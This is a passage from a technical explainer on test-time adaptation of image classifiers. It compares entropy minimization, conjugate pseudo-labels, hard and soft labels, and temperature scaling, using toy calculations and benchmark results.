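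The first case succeeds only because the pull fades as predictions become more confident. Four of the six points start on the positive side, so if every input pulled equally hard, b would rise and the model would assign everything to class B. But the confident members of class B hardly pull at all, so the points near the boundary determine which way it moves.

In both cases, the strongest single pull comes from a correctly classified point, so it does not determine the outcome. Nielen and colleagues found something similar in a ResNet-50. An earlier explanation of collapse was that a small number of inputs with very large gradients caused it. They grouped inputs by the size of the gradient each would produce before any adaptation, then adapted the model on each group separately. Performance was essentially the same for all groups, both where adaptation worked and where it failed.

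If the model in the example adapted only on the misclassified point at 0.1, b would rise and the mistake would become more confident. Yet Press and colleagues improved a network's accuracy by adapting it only on images that it initially got wrong. A model with only one number per input cannot reproduce that result, which must depend on the many features that images of different classes share in a real network.

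### Lowering entropy without changing any answer

Multiplying all the logits by a number greater than 1, like the doubling from 2, 1, 0 to 4, 2, 0, also lowers the entropy. At a multiplier of 1, the derivative of H with respect to the multiplier is minus the variance of the logits under the predicted probabilities, which is negative unless all the logits are equal. Minimizing entropy therefore increases the multiplier for every such input, whether its prediction is right or wrong, while the inputs' effects on b partly cancel.

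In the example after the smaller shift, doubling the factor from 4 to 8 lowers the total entropy from 1.33 to 0.79, but the point at 0.1 is still misclassified. Moving the boundary to the correct place lowers the entropy only to 0.95.

The larger scale also changes which way b moves. With z = 8(x + b), the correctly classified point at −0.4 has z = −3.2, and its pull has weakened to −0.120. The misclassified point now has z = 0.8 and a stronger pull of +0.171. The sum is +0.05 instead of −0.16, so the boundary moves left and settles near −0.14, between these two points. The shift is the same as before, but because the classifier is overconfident, the misclassified point stays misclassified.

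Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured in *EVA-0* how much of the entropy reduction in a real network comes from scaling the logits. They adapted a vision transformer to heavily blurred ImageNet images, then recomputed the entropy after rescaling all logits to the average size of the source model's logits. They also tested an optimizer that estimates its update direction from the loss at randomly perturbed parameters instead of using backpropagation.

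| | Accuracy | Entropy | Entropy after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 35.6% | 3.39 | 3.33 |
| Ordinary gradients | 55.3% | 1.50 | 2.65 |
| Random perturbations | 46.7% | 2.43 | 3.20 |

With ordinary gradients, only about a third of the fall in entropy remained after rescaling, and with random perturbations about a seventh. Accuracy still rose by 20 and 11 points respectively, so adaptation can succeed even when most of the fall in entropy comes from scaling. The raw fall is then a poor measure of how much the model has improved.

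Scaling can also do harm. Chen and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on a stream of images whose class mix changed abruptly. Entropy minimization lowered its accuracy from 31.4% to 23.8%. A version of the loss that ignores logit size prevented the drop but, at 31.7%, hardly improved on the unadapted model. Also subtracting a running average of the model's outputs, which counteracts the drift toward a few dominant classes, raised accuracy to 48.0%. *ZeroSiam* also reports that logit size grew rapidly when Tent adapted a ResNet-50 to images with heavy snow.

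### Why it matters which parameters adapt

Entropy minimization can correct errors only if a change in the parameters affects many inputs in a similar way. The single parameter b is the extreme case, because changing b to make one input more confident moves all the others by the same amount. A model that can adjust each input separately can become more confident in every prediction, including the wrong ones, without changing any predicted class. This is a good reason to adapt only the channel scales and shifts of the normalization layers, as Tent does, since each of them acts on every image.

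However, the number of updated parameters doesn't by itself determine whether adaptation helps. Wang and colleagues never improved on the unadapted model by updating all its parameters, but updating more of them did help on VisDA-C, a benchmark that trains a classifier on rendered 3D models and tests it on real images. The unadapted model had an error rate of 56.1%. Updating only the normalization layers reduced it to 45.6%, and updating every layer except the final classifier reduced it to 39.6%. Freezing the final layer may matter because it keeps the boundaries between classes fixed while the features move. In the example, b can likewise be seen as moving the inputs past a fixed boundary.

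Adapting only the normalization layers can still lead to different solutions. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, runs that adapted only these layers from the same starting point reached similar entropy but very different accuracy. Across five random seeds, the parameters moved an average distance of 0.92 from the start and ended an average of 0.51 apart.

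## Why entropy rather than some other loss?

Entropy is one of many quantities that fall as a classifier becomes more confident. Someone adapting a model could instead maximize the probability of the top class, widen the gap between the two highest logits, or train the model on its own predicted labels. Wang and colleagues chose entropy for Tent because it rose and fell with the error on corrupted images, which leaves open whether another loss would work better. In *Test-Time Adaptation via Conjugate Pseudo-labels*, Goyal, Sun and colleagues (2022) searched for a better loss by learning one from data. The learned loss resembled entropy only when the classifier had been trained with cross-entropy, and they used the training loss to explain why.

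### Learning the loss from data

Goyal and colleagues replaced the entropy formula with a small neural network that takes the logits for one input and outputs a single number, which serves as the adaptation loss. They trained this loss network by meta-learning, which alternates between two steps:

1. The classifier takes one gradient step on unlabeled corrupted images to lower the learned loss.
2. The procedure measures the updated classifier's ordinary cross-entropy loss on labeled corrupted images, then adjusts the loss network so that steps like the first one lower it further.

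The second step needs labels from the target data, so this isn't a practical adaptation method. Goyal and colleagues used it only to find out what a good loss looks like.

Their classifier was a ResNet-26 trained on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy. They learned the loss on four validation corruptions from CIFAR-10-C and tested it on the 15 standard ones. Adapting with the learned loss gave an error of 12.35%, compared with 13.14% for Tent.

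To see what function the network had learned, they varied the logit of one class, held the others fixed, and plotted the output. The curve closely matched

α · H(softmax(h/T))

where h is the vector of logits, T is a temperature and α is a constant. This is ordinary entropy, computed after dividing the logits by T. When they adapted the classifier with the fitted formula in place of the network, the error was 12.32%, so the temperature and the constant account for the whole gain over Tent.

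They then repeated the experiment with a classifier trained on the squared loss, which penalizes the squared distance between the outputs and the label. The learned loss now looked like an upside-down parabola and gave an error of 13.48%, compared with 14.57% for entropy. A fitted quadratic function did slightly better than the network.

The result held for other types and severities of corruption, for a ResNet-50, and for training on CIFAR-100. Using the squared loss instead of cross-entropy in the second meta-learning step also barely changed the learned function. Its shape changed only when the classifier had been trained with a different loss, although the best α and T varied between settings.

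The learned loss did not always match entropy this closely. When a classifier trained on photographs of house numbers (SVHN) was adapted to the handwritten digits of USPS, its error was 20.13% with the learned loss and 22.57% with plain entropy. The fitted entropy reached only 22.22%, so most of the learned loss's improvement came from something the formula didn't capture. The experiment also considered only losses that depend on the logits of one input at a time. This excluded, for example, a loss that penalizes a model for assigning too many inputs in a batch to the same class.

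### Deriving the loss from the training loss

Goyal and colleagues explain the pattern with the convex conjugate, a standard tool from optimization. The argument applies to any training loss of the form

L(h, y) = f(h) − y·h

where h is the model's output, y is the label written as a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, and y·h is the sum of the products of their entries. Cross-entropy has this form. The loss is −log p_c for the correct class c, and since log p_c = h_c − log Σ_i exp(h_i), we get

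L(h, y) = log Σ_i exp(h_i) − y·h

so f(h) = log Σ_i exp(h_i).

A large network can fit its training examples almost individually. After successful training, its loss on each example is therefore close to the lowest value that any output could achieve:

min_h [f(h) − y·h] = −max_h [y·h − f(h)] = −f*(y)

Here f*, the convex conjugate of f, is the maximum in the middle expression. The loss of a well-trained model is thus about −f*(y), but we still need the label y to compute it.

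At the minimum, the derivative of f(h) − y·h with respect to h is zero, which means that

∇f(h) = y

The gradient of f at the model's output therefore equals the label, and we can compute this gradient without knowing the label. Substituting it for y gives the conjugate adaptation loss:

L_conj(h) = −f*(∇f(h)) = f(h) − ∇f(h)·h

The second equality holds because, if f is convex, h attains the maximum in the definition of f* when y = ∇f(h).

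For cross-entropy, differentiating log Σ_i exp(h_i) with respect to h_i gives exp(h_i) / Σ_j exp(h_j), which is the softmax probability p_i. The conjugate loss is then

L_conj(h) = log Σ_j exp(h_j) − Σ_i p_i h_i = −Σ_i p_i (h_i − log Σ_j exp(h_j)) = −Σ_i p_i log p_i

which is the prediction entropy. The derivation arrives at Tent's objective without assuming anything about confidence.

The conjugate loss also equals the original training loss with the label replaced by ∇f(h), which Goyal and colleagues call the conjugate pseudo-label. For cross-entropy, this pseudo-label is the model's own predicted probabilities, which matches Grandvalet and Bengio's view of entropy minimization as self-training.

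For other losses, the conjugate pseudo-label ∇f(h) can be read as the class frequencies at which h would already be the best output. If a model outputs h for a large group of inputs, and the classes in that group occur in these proportions, no other single output for the whole group would have a lower average training loss.

### Squared loss and PolyLoss

The squared loss is ½‖h − y‖² = ½‖h‖² − y·h + ½‖y‖², where ‖h‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The last term is ½ for every label with a single 1, so we can drop it and use f(h) = ½‖h‖². Its gradient is h, so the pseudo-label is the output itself, and the conjugate loss is

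½‖h‖² − h·h = −½‖h‖²

This is the upside-down parabola from the meta-learning experiment. If we had kept ½‖y‖² and substituted h for y there too, the loss would be zero for every output. We could drop the term as a constant because a true label always has a single 1.

Minimizing −½‖h‖² pushes every output away from zero in proportion to its size. Unlike the push from minimizing entropy, this push doesn't fade as the output grows, and the loss has no lower bound. Dividing the outputs by a temperature only multiplies the loss by a constant, which has the same effect as changing the learning rate.

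PolyLoss is a newer training loss that adds a term to cross-entropy:

L_poly = −log p_c + ε(1 − p_c)

where c is the correct class and ε is a constant. It does not quite fit the form f(h) − y·h, because the extra term also multiplies the label by a function of the logits. Goyal and colleagues write it as f(h) − y·g(h), with the same f as before and g(h) = h − ε(1 − p). Setting the derivative to zero now gives

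ỹ = (I + ε diag(p) − ε p pᵀ)⁻¹ p

where ỹ is the pseudo-label, I is the identity matrix, and diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal. For two classes, this reduces to

ỹ_1 − ỹ_2 = (p_1 − p_2) / (1 + 2ε p_1 p_2)

Logits of 2 and 0 give softmax probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. For PolyLoss with ε = 6, a value that Goyal and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, the conjugate pseudo-label is only 0.67 and 0.33. This is because a model that minimizes PolyLoss on inputs of which 67% belong to the first class will output 88% for that class. Entropy uses the softmax probabilities themselves as the label, while the conjugate pseudo-label corrects for this overconfidence.

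### How well the derived losses work

For classifiers trained with cross-entropy, the conjugate loss is entropy, usually with a temperature. Goyal and colleagues compared it with three alternatives. Hard pseudo-labeling trains the model on its own top predicted class and skips predictions below a confidence threshold. Robust pseudo-labeling uses a loss that limits the influence of wrong labels. MEMO minimizes the entropy of the average prediction over several altered copies of an image. The table gives error rates in percent, averaged over the highest severity for CIFAR and over all severities for ImageNet-C. "Tuned" means that Goyal and colleagues chose the temperature using labeled validation corruptions.

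| | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 29.54 | 62.26 | 61.89 |
| Hard pseudo-labels | 13.95 | 45.22 | 45.43 |
| Robust pseudo-labels, tuned | 12.85 | 36.37 | 45.61 |
| MEMO, tuned | 12.51 | 37.38 | 48.91 |
| Entropy, T = 1 | 13.07 | 41.15 | 45.82 |
| Entropy, tuned | 12.51 | 36.10 | 45.36 |

Tuned entropy is best or tied for best on all three benchmarks, but the margins are small. Without tuning, entropy does worse than MEMO on both CIFAR benchmarks and worse than hard pseudo-labels on ImageNet-C.

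The derivation is easier to test with PolyLoss, because there it yields a loss other than entropy. Here the temperature is again tuned for the first three rows and fixed at 1 for the others.

| Target data | No adaptation | Entropy | Conjugate loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 30.22 | 12.23 | 12.08 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 63.91 | 38.23 | 36.83 |
| ImageNet-C | 62.18 | 45.50 | 44.01 |
| MNIST digits, from SVHN | 28.33 | 14.28 | 10.73 |
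| ImageNet-R (drawings and other renditions) | 64.19 | 58.25 | 55.63 |
| VisDA-C | 58.13 | 44.11 | 38.42 |

The conjugate loss has the lowest error in every comparison, by up to 5.7 points, but the exact pseudo-label may matter less than the loss used with it. When Goyal and colleagues used PolyLoss with plain softmax probabilities as labels, this simpler method achieved most of the improvement over entropy on VisDA-C, with an error of 39.63%.

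The evidence for the squared loss is weaker. In the supplement's CIFAR-10-C benchmark, the conjugate loss had an error of 12.99% and entropy had 13.24%, a much smaller gap than in the meta-learning experiment. On CIFAR-100-C, entropy with a tuned temperature did slightly better than the conjugate loss, with an error of 43.21% against 43.39%.

*Towards Understanding GD with Hard and Conjugate Pseudo-Labels for Test-Time Adaptation* (Wang and Wibisono, 2023) proves that, for the squared loss under a Gaussian model of the data, gradient descent with conjugate labels gets arbitrarily close to the best predictor, while gradient descent with hard labels does not.

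### A case where entropy fails

Goyal and colleagues also built an artificial problem in which using entropy with the wrong training loss makes a model worse. It has two classes, labeled −1 and +1, each a Gaussian cloud in 100 dimensions. They created three target datasets by moving the mean and shape of each cloud 60%, 65% or 70% of the way toward a new, randomly chosen cloud. They trained a linear classifier with the exponential loss, e^(−yz), where y is the label and z is the classifier's score for an input.

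This loss also fits the expanded form, because for a label of −1 or +1

e^(−yz) = ½(e^z + e^(−z)) − y · ½(e^z − e^(−z))

The pseudo-label is (e^z − e^(−z)) / (e^z + e^(−z)), a number between −1 and +1, and the conjugate loss is 2 / (e^z + e^(−z)). Like entropy, this loss is highest at the boundary and falls toward zero on both sides.

After the two milder shifts, the model's accuracy rose faster with the conjugate loss than with entropy. After the most severe shift, the conjugate loss still improved accuracy, while entropy reduced it.

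The same score corresponds to different probabilities under the exponential loss and entropy. With the exponential loss, a score of 1 is optimal when 88% of inputs with that score are positive. Entropy uses the sigmoid function, the two-class version of softmax, which turns a score of 1 into a probability of 73% and so understates the classifier's confidence.

Entropy's pull also fades more slowly far from the boundary. The conjugate loss pulls hardest at z = 0.88, and by z = 3 its pull has dropped to 20% of its maximum. Entropy pulls hardest at z = 1.54 and still has 61% of its maximum at z = 3. Inputs far from the boundary, including confident mistakes, therefore have more influence with entropy. This may be why entropy failed after the most severe shift, although the experiment did not test that explanation.

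### What the temperature does

The derivation doesn't include a temperature, so it yields the entropy of the model's actual probabilities (T = 1). Yet tuning T reduced the error on CIFAR-100-C by 5 points, more than the difference between tuned entropy and any of the tuned alternatives. The best values of T were 2 on the two CIFAR benchmarks and 1.5 on ImageNet-C.

With two classes, dividing the logits by T moves the entropy's largest gradient from a logit gap of 1.54 to 1.54 × T. At T = 2, the most influential inputs are those the unscaled model classifies with 96% confidence, compared with 82% at T = 1. Raising the temperature gives confident inputs more weight relative to inputs near the boundary. Ma and colleagues found that the best temperature is higher when the source model is more confident on the target data on average, though they applied the temperature to only one of the two parts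 of entropy. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the temperature may also act as a regularizer, making predictions less confident and so preventing updates from changing the model too much.

They used labels to choose T, which someone adapting a deployed model would not have. A reasonable guess can still work. For a cross-entropy classifier trained on SVHN and adapted to MNIST, they had no validation data and set T = 2, which lowered the error from 14.41% to 9.26%. Choosing the setting with the lowest entropy is not a safe substitute for using labels. In *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (2024), Tent's average accuracy was 16.37% with the settings that gave the lowest entropy and 48.31% with settings chosen using the true labels.

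The independent comparison *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found no consistent advantage for conjugate pseudo-labels over Tent. The error was 22.9% with conjugate pseudo-labels and 21.7% with Tent on CIFAR-10-C, and 62.2% against 61.9% on ImageNet-C. The conjugate labels did slightly better on PACS, which tests transfer between photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, at 21.8% against 22.7%. For standard classifiers trained with cross-entropy, the two methods differ only in their settings, so the derivation predicts similar results. The settings matter far more than the measured differences between the methods. On CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, Tent's accuracy ranged from 14.5% to 73.7% when Zhao and colleagues changed only the learning rate and the number of steps per batch.

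Other losses can work better than entropy even for models trained with cross-entropy. Ma and colleagues split the entropy into two parts, the same f(h) and −p·h that appear in the conjugate derivation. Adjusting the temperature of one and the weight of the other raised the accuracy of the vision transformer ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-C from 53.1% to 56.0%. They chose those values using labels for about a fifth of the test data, so they consider the result an upper bound for classical entropy minimization.

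Their full method, AdaDEM, reached 61.5% without labels. It rescales each input's loss and replaces the first part with a term based on a running average of the model's predictions for each class. That average depends on many inputs, so Goyal and colleagues' loss network could not have learned it. Niu and colleagues list other alternatives to entropy, including a free-energy objective and a measure of confidence over a region of similar inputs.

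### The gap between entropy and the true loss

The derivation replaces the true label with the model's own output, so it is only as good as that output. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that the argument describes self-training in general and does not address distribution shift. It applies to the target data only if the source parameters are already reasonably close to the best ones for that data. They leave open which kinds of real-world shift meet this condition.

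We can calculate exactly how much is lost when the condition fails. The true loss is f(h) − y·h and the entropy is f(h) − p·h, so

true loss − entropy = (p − y)·h

The difference is zero if the predicted probabilities equal the label. It can also be zero if the logits are all the same, because then every class has the same loss. In other cases it depends on which class is correct, as this table shows for two classes:

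| Logits | Top-class probability | Entropy | True loss if the top class is right | True loss if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 73% | 0.582 | 0.313 | 1.313 |
| 2, 0 | 88% | 0.365 | 0.127 | 2.127 |
| 4, 0 | 98% | 0.090 | 0.018 | 4.018 |

Entropy slightly overestimates the true loss when a prediction is correct, and the gap shrinks as the model becomes more confident. When the prediction is wrong, entropy underestimates the true loss, and the gap grows without limit as confidence increases. For example, with logits of 4 and 0, the true loss on a wrong prediction is more than 40 times the entropy.

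*When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) studies this gap for all proper losses, which are losses whose average is lowest when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. Each proper loss has its own version of entropy, which is the average loss the model would have if its probabilities were correct. For the squared error of predicted probabilities with two classes, this is p(1 − p). Shannon entropy is the version for cross-entropy, which is another reason to pair the two. *Adaptive Debiasing Tsallis Entropy for Test-Time Adaptation* uses a family of entropies that includes the multi-class version for squared error, 1 − Σ_i p_i².

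### Equal averages

Entropy can differ from the true loss on every input and still equal it on average. Suppose a model outputs logits of 2 and 0 for each of a thousand images, and the first class is correct for 88.1% of them, as the model predicts. The true loss is 0.127 on those images and 2.127 on the rest, so the average is 0.881 × 0.127 + 0.119 × 2.127 = 0.365, which is also the entropy of each prediction.

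A model is calibrated if, for every set of probabilities it outputs, the classes occur with those frequencies. The average of (p − y)·h is then zero, so average entropy equals average loss. If the distribution shifts so that the first class is correct for only 60% of these images but the logits stay the same, the average loss rises to 0.927 while the entropy remains at 0.365.

Equal averages require less than calibration. Suppose that we multiply all the logits by a number β, which is the same as dividing them by a temperature of 1/β. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, proved that the slope of the average loss with respect to β is

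(average loss − average entropy) / β

At the value of β that minimizes the loss on a labeled dataset, the slope is zero, so the average loss equals the average entropy. If the average loss exceeds the average entropy, the model is overconfident, and lowering β reduces the loss. Fitting the temperature therefore requires labels, but only to learn a single number.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), which popularized this method for neural networks, shows the effect on CIFAR-100. As training continued, the entropy on validation data fell steadily while the loss began to rise, so the network became overconfident. After the researchers fitted the temperature, the two curves coincided. For a 110-layer ResNet, this lowered the test loss from 1.50 to 1.04 and left the error rate unchanged at 27.83%.

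Average entropy can match average loss even when the two differ widely within groups of inputs. For example, a model might be overconfident on foggy images and underconfident on clear ones by the same amount, so that its entropy is too low on the foggy images but right on average. Gollakota and colleagues showed that, for two classes, a separate model that sees the inputs can predict the classifier's loss better than entropy does only if the classifier is miscalibrated on some group of inputs that such a model can identify. In their experiments, the separate model's advantage over entropy grew with this kind of miscalibration.

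### Different gradients

Even where entropy and true loss are equal, their gradients usually differ, and adaptation follows the gradient. Consider again the thousand images, each with logits of 2 and 0, where the first class is correct for 88.1% of them. Since the probabilities are right, no change to the shared logits can reduce the average true loss. Minimizing entropy still moves the logits apart. If gradient descent moves them to 4 and 0, entropy falls from 0.365 to 0.090, but the average true loss rises from 0.365 to 0.495. Accuracy doesn't change, because each image's predicted class stays the same.

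The gradients also differ for individual inputs. If the second class is correct for one of these images, minimizing the true loss moves the logit gap toward that class with a gradient of magnitude 0.881, while minimizing entropy moves it toward the first class with a gradient of magnitude 0.210.

In the six-point example from the previous section, where only b can adapt, the two gradients agree after the smaller shift and conflict after the larger one. These are the totals over the six points before adaptation:

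| | Shift of 0.6 | Shift of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1.33 | 1.39 |
| True loss | 1.14 | 4.29 |
| Sum of the entropy pulls | −0.16 | +0.12 |
| Sum of the true-loss pulls | −0.78 | −1.86 |

A negative sum means that descent lowers b, which moves the boundary toward the gap between the classes. After the smaller shift, both losses move b in the right direction, though the entropy's pull is about a fifth as strong as the true loss's. After the larger shift, the true loss pulls harder in that direction, but the entropy pulls b the wrong way. The true loss is almost four times as high as after the smaller shift, while the entropy has barely changed.

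## Do hard labels, soft labels and entropy push the model the same way?

Hard labels and entropy both push a prediction toward its own top class, but they push hardest on different inputs. A soft label that stays fixed during the gradient step does not push at all. All three losses have the same formula, the cross-entropy between a label y and the model's prediction p:

−Σ_c y_c log p_c

A hard pseudo-label sets y to 1 for the top class and 0 for the others. A soft pseudo-label sets y to the model's current probabilities and holds them constant. Entropy also uses the current probabilities as the label, but the label changes with the model, so gradient descent can lower the loss by changing the label.

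### The gradient on the logits

For any fixed label y, the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to logit i is p_i − y_i, so gradient descent changes each logit in proportion to y_i − p_i. For the photograph with logits 2, 1 and 0, a hard label of cat gives changes proportional to +0.335 for cat, −0.245 for dog and −0.090 for fox. The change for the leading class is proportional to one minus its probability, so it is largest when the model is least certain.

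With a fixed soft label, y_i equals p_i, so every pull is zero. The loss is 0.83, the same as the entropy, but changing the logits cannot lower it because p is already the best prediction for a label of p. The same is true of every conjugate pseudo-label, which is by definition the label that makes the current output optimal.

Entropy's entire gradient therefore comes through the label. Moving the label's probability toward cat, the class with the lowest loss, lowers the weighted average, and the label can move only if the prediction does. This effect produces the pulls of +0.283, −0.141 and −0.142 calculated earlier. Calling entropy minimization self-training on soft labels is thus correct for the value of the loss but misleading for its gradient.

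With two classes, let p be the leading class's probability and z the amount by which its logit exceeds the other's. The pull toward the leading class is 1 − p for a hard label and z p (1 − p) for entropy. The table also includes a sharpened soft label, which is computed from the model's doubled logits and then held fixed.

| Confidence | Hard label | Fixed soft label | Fixed soft label, sharpened | Entropy |
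|---|---|---|---|---|
| just over 50% | 0.500 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 62% | 0.378 | 0 | 0.109 | 0.118 |
| 73% | 0.269 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.197 |
| 82% | 0.177 | 0 | 0.133 | 0.224 |
| 95% | 0.047 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.136 |
| 99.3% | 0.007 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.033 |

The hard label produces a larger gradient than entropy below about 78% confidence and a smaller one above it. At 99.3% confidence, entropy's gradient is five times as large.

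This difference can determine whether adaptation corrects a mistake. In the six-point example after the shift of 0.6, the misclassified point at x = 0.1 has little pull under entropy minimization, which corrects it. With hard labels, it has the strongest pull of the six points (0.401, compared with 0.168 for its correctly classified neighbor), and the boundary moves in the wrong direction.

| Loss | Sum of pulls at the start | Boundary moves from 0 to | Errors afterward |
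|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | −0.16 | 0.6 | 0 of 6 |
| Fixed soft label | 0 | 0 | 1 of 6 |
| Hard label | +0.22 | −0.13 | 1 of 6 |

Near misses are the hardest mistakes to correct when training on hard labels and the easiest when minimizing entropy. *Test-Time Adaptation to Distribution Shift by Confidence Maximization and Input Transformation* (Mummadi, Rambach and colleagues, 2021) similarly objects that hard labels change the network most where its own labels are least reliable.

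### When temperature makes a soft label useful

A soft label has an effect if its temperature differs from the prediction's. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (Rusak, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) shows which temperatures make predictions more confident and which make them less confident. In its setup, a teacher model supplies the labels and a student model learns from them. Before the softmax, the teacher divides its logits by a temperature τ_t and the student divides its own by τ_s. As τ_t approaches zero, the labels become hard.

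Rusak and colleagues analyze a linear classifier with two classes and follow its scores on only two inputs. If both scores are zero, both predictions are 50%, and the classifier has lost all information about those inputs. They call this collapse, although it differs from the end state in which a model assigns every input to one class. Whether training leads to zero scores depends on whether a step makes a small score s larger or smaller.

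Near zero, a score s at temperature τ gives a probability of about ½ + s/(4τ). If the label stays fixed during the step, the pull is the label minus the prediction, divided by τ_s:

(s / 4τ_s) · (1/τ_t − 1/τ_s)

This has the same sign as s, and so makes the score grow, only if τ_s > τ_t, meaning the teacher is sharper than the student. At equal temperatures it is zero, as in the table above.

If the gradient also passes through the label, as it does with entropy, it adds s / (4τ_s τ_t), and the total becomes

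(s / 4τ_s) · (2/τ_t − 1/τ_s)

The score now grows if τ_s > τ_t/2. Ordinary entropy meets this condition because both temperatures are 1, and hard labels always meet the condition for fixed labels. In the full proof, the two inputs also affect each other through their similarity, which changes how fast the scores grow or shrink but doesn't change either condition.

Rusak and colleagues simulated the two-input model over a grid of temperatures, then adapted a real network to CIFAR-10-C over a similar grid. The temperatures at which adaptation worked closely matched the predictions. The theory narrows the search for good temperatures, but it contains no true labels, so it can't be used to check whether the growing scores are right. It also doesn't rule out drift toward a single class. In their ImageNet-C experiments, adaptation with either entropy or pseudo-labels broke down when the learning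 rate was high or the network made too many passes through the data.

### The comparison on ImageNet

Rusak and colleagues compared the losses by adapting the normalization layers of a ResNet-50 to four ImageNet-C corruptions reserved for tuning. They measured the mean corruption error (lower is better), which divides a model's error on each corruption by that of AlexNet, an older network, and averages the results.

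| Method | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 69.5% |
| New normalization statistics, no gradient steps | 60.2% |
| Soft pseudo-labels | 60.1% |
| Hard pseudo-labels | 53.8% |
| Hard pseudo-labels, only above 50% confidence | 51.9% |
| Entropy | 50.0% |
| Noise-robust pseudo-labels | 48.9% |

Soft pseudo-labels performed almost the same as taking no gradient steps, as expected from the zero gradient. The teacher in this test changed only once per pass through the data, so at the start of each pass the student was learning from its own predictions.

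Noise-robust pseudo-labels are hard labels with a different loss, (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability of the labeled class and q is a constant, here 0.8. Its gradient is the ordinary hard-label gradient multiplied by p^q. If the top class has a probability of only 10%, as can happen with a thousand classes, this factor reduces the size of the gradient on its logit from 0.90 to 0.14. The loss therefore gives uncertain inputs less weight, which may be why adding a confidence threshold did not improve it.

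On the 15 test corruptions of ImageNet-C, the ResNet-50's mean corruption error was 51.6% with entropy and 50.5% with robust labels. The gap was wider on ImageNet-R, where its plain error rates were 56.1% and 54.1%. For the largest network, EfficientNet-L2, the ImageNet-R errors were 19.7% and 17.4%. Entropy did better on small datasets. On CIFAR-10-C, three networks had errors of 13.3%, 8.5% and 13.1% with entropy and 13.7%, 9.0% and 15.1% with robust labels. Rusak and colleagues recommend testing both on a new dataset but do not establish why the ranking changes.

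Robust labels also worked better than entropy over long adaptation. At the same learning rate, error on the tuning corruptions rose from 50.0% after one pass to 53.5% after five with entropy, but fell from 51.1% to 48.9% with robust labels. At a learning rate ten times higher, error after one pass was 72.5% with entropy and 52.5% with robust labels.

Plain hard labels can work about as well as entropy in a real network, although they fail in the six-point example. When Rusak and colleagues adapted a smaller network, ResNet-18, to the most severe corruptions, one pass cut the error from 85.4% to 62.5% with hard labels and to 62.8% with entropy. A real network has many adaptable parameters and a thousand classes, so a narrowly misclassified point is much less likely to determine where the boundary goes.

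### Which labels lead to the best classifier?

These experiments do not explain where each loss eventually takes a model, but Wang and Wibisono do so for a simple case. The two classes are equally common, and each target input is +μ or −μ, depending on its class, plus random noise with variance σ² in every direction. A linear classifier with weights w predicts the class of an input x from the sign of w·x, the weighted sum of the input's coordinates. The classifier's error depends only on the angle between w and μ, and is lowest when they point the same way.

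The weights have a useful part along μ and a perpendicular part that only adds noise. Wang and Wibisono assume that the useful part is positive at the start, meaning the source model is better than chance on the target data. They need this assumption because the losses they study are the same for w and −w, so a model that starts out worse than chance would follow the mirror-image path and end with the two classes swapped.

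**Squared loss with hard labels.** Suppose there is no noise, so every input x is exactly μ or −μ. The hard label is +1 or −1, and a gradient step changes w in proportion to (label − score)x. The useful part of w grows until the scores reach ±1, where the gradient is zero. The perpendicular part never changes, because every input lies along μ. The angle therefore shrinks at first and then stays constant.

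In Wang and Wibisono's simulation, μ has length 1, and the starting model has a useful part of 0.657 and a perpendicular part of 0.754, which puts it at 49 degrees to μ. With small steps, hard labels raise the useful part to 1 and reduce the angle to 37 degrees. At the simulation's noise level, this lowers the error from 20% to about 15%, compared with 10% for the best classifier.

On the noise-free inputs it adapts to, however, the model already makes no mistakes. The failure is in the direction of w, and it lowers accuracy only on noisier data. A learning rate above 2/‖μ‖² can do worse, because the useful part of w can change sign at every step, leaving the model no better than guessing at every other step.

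With **squared loss and conjugate labels**, the pull is proportional to the score, so it never fades. On average, one step with learning rate η multiplies the useful part by 1 + η(‖μ‖² + σ²) and the perpendicular part by 1 + ησ². Their ratio grows exponentially, so the angle can become arbitrarily small. With a learning rate of 0.1 and the simulation's values, about 27 steps bring it below 6 degrees.

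This procedure finds the direction in which the inputs vary most, and uses nothing else about them. In the Gaussian model, that direction is μ because the noise is equally large in every direction. If an irrelevant feature caused more variation than the classes do, the procedure would turn the classifier toward that feature instead. The proof therefore shows that conjugate labels have an advantage when the classes are the main source of variation.

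**Logistic and exponential loss.** Logistic loss is cross-entropy for two classes, so its conjugate loss is the entropy. With either loss, the model reaches the best direction in the noise-free case, whether it trains on hard or conjugate labels. For conjugate labels, the proof requires a source model that is more than just better than chance. With logistic loss, that model must give the class mean more than about 73% confidence. Progress is much slower than with the squared loss, because each step adds less as confidence grows. The proof guarantees only that the ratio of the useful part to the perpendicular part grows about as fast as the logarithm of the number of steps.

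Conjugate labels should be somewhat faster than hard labels because they change the model more once it is confident. Wang and Wibisono compared the methods in simulations with noisy data, using the best learning rate for each, and found lower errors with conjugate labels for both losses. The theory assumes unlimited unlabeled data and two classes. The only earlier work they knew of on how gradient descent behaves with pseudo-labels was a 2020 proof by Yining Chen and colleagues, which covers hard labels and data with a spurious feature.

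### Losses that keep pulling on confident inputs

Mummadi and colleagues, like Ma and colleagues, object that entropy's pull fades on confident inputs, as does the pull of hard labels. They propose a loss based on the ratio between the top class's probability and the total probability of all the other classes:

−log (p_top / Σ_{c≠top} p_c)

This loss always has a gradient of −1 on the top logit, so every input has equal influence. A soft version averages the loss over all classes, weighted by their probabilities. With two classes, the size of its gradient is zero at the decision boundary, 0.86 at 73% confidence and 1.05 at 99.3%. Like entropy, the soft version therefore has a weak gradient on uncertain inputs, but its gradient is strong on confident ones.

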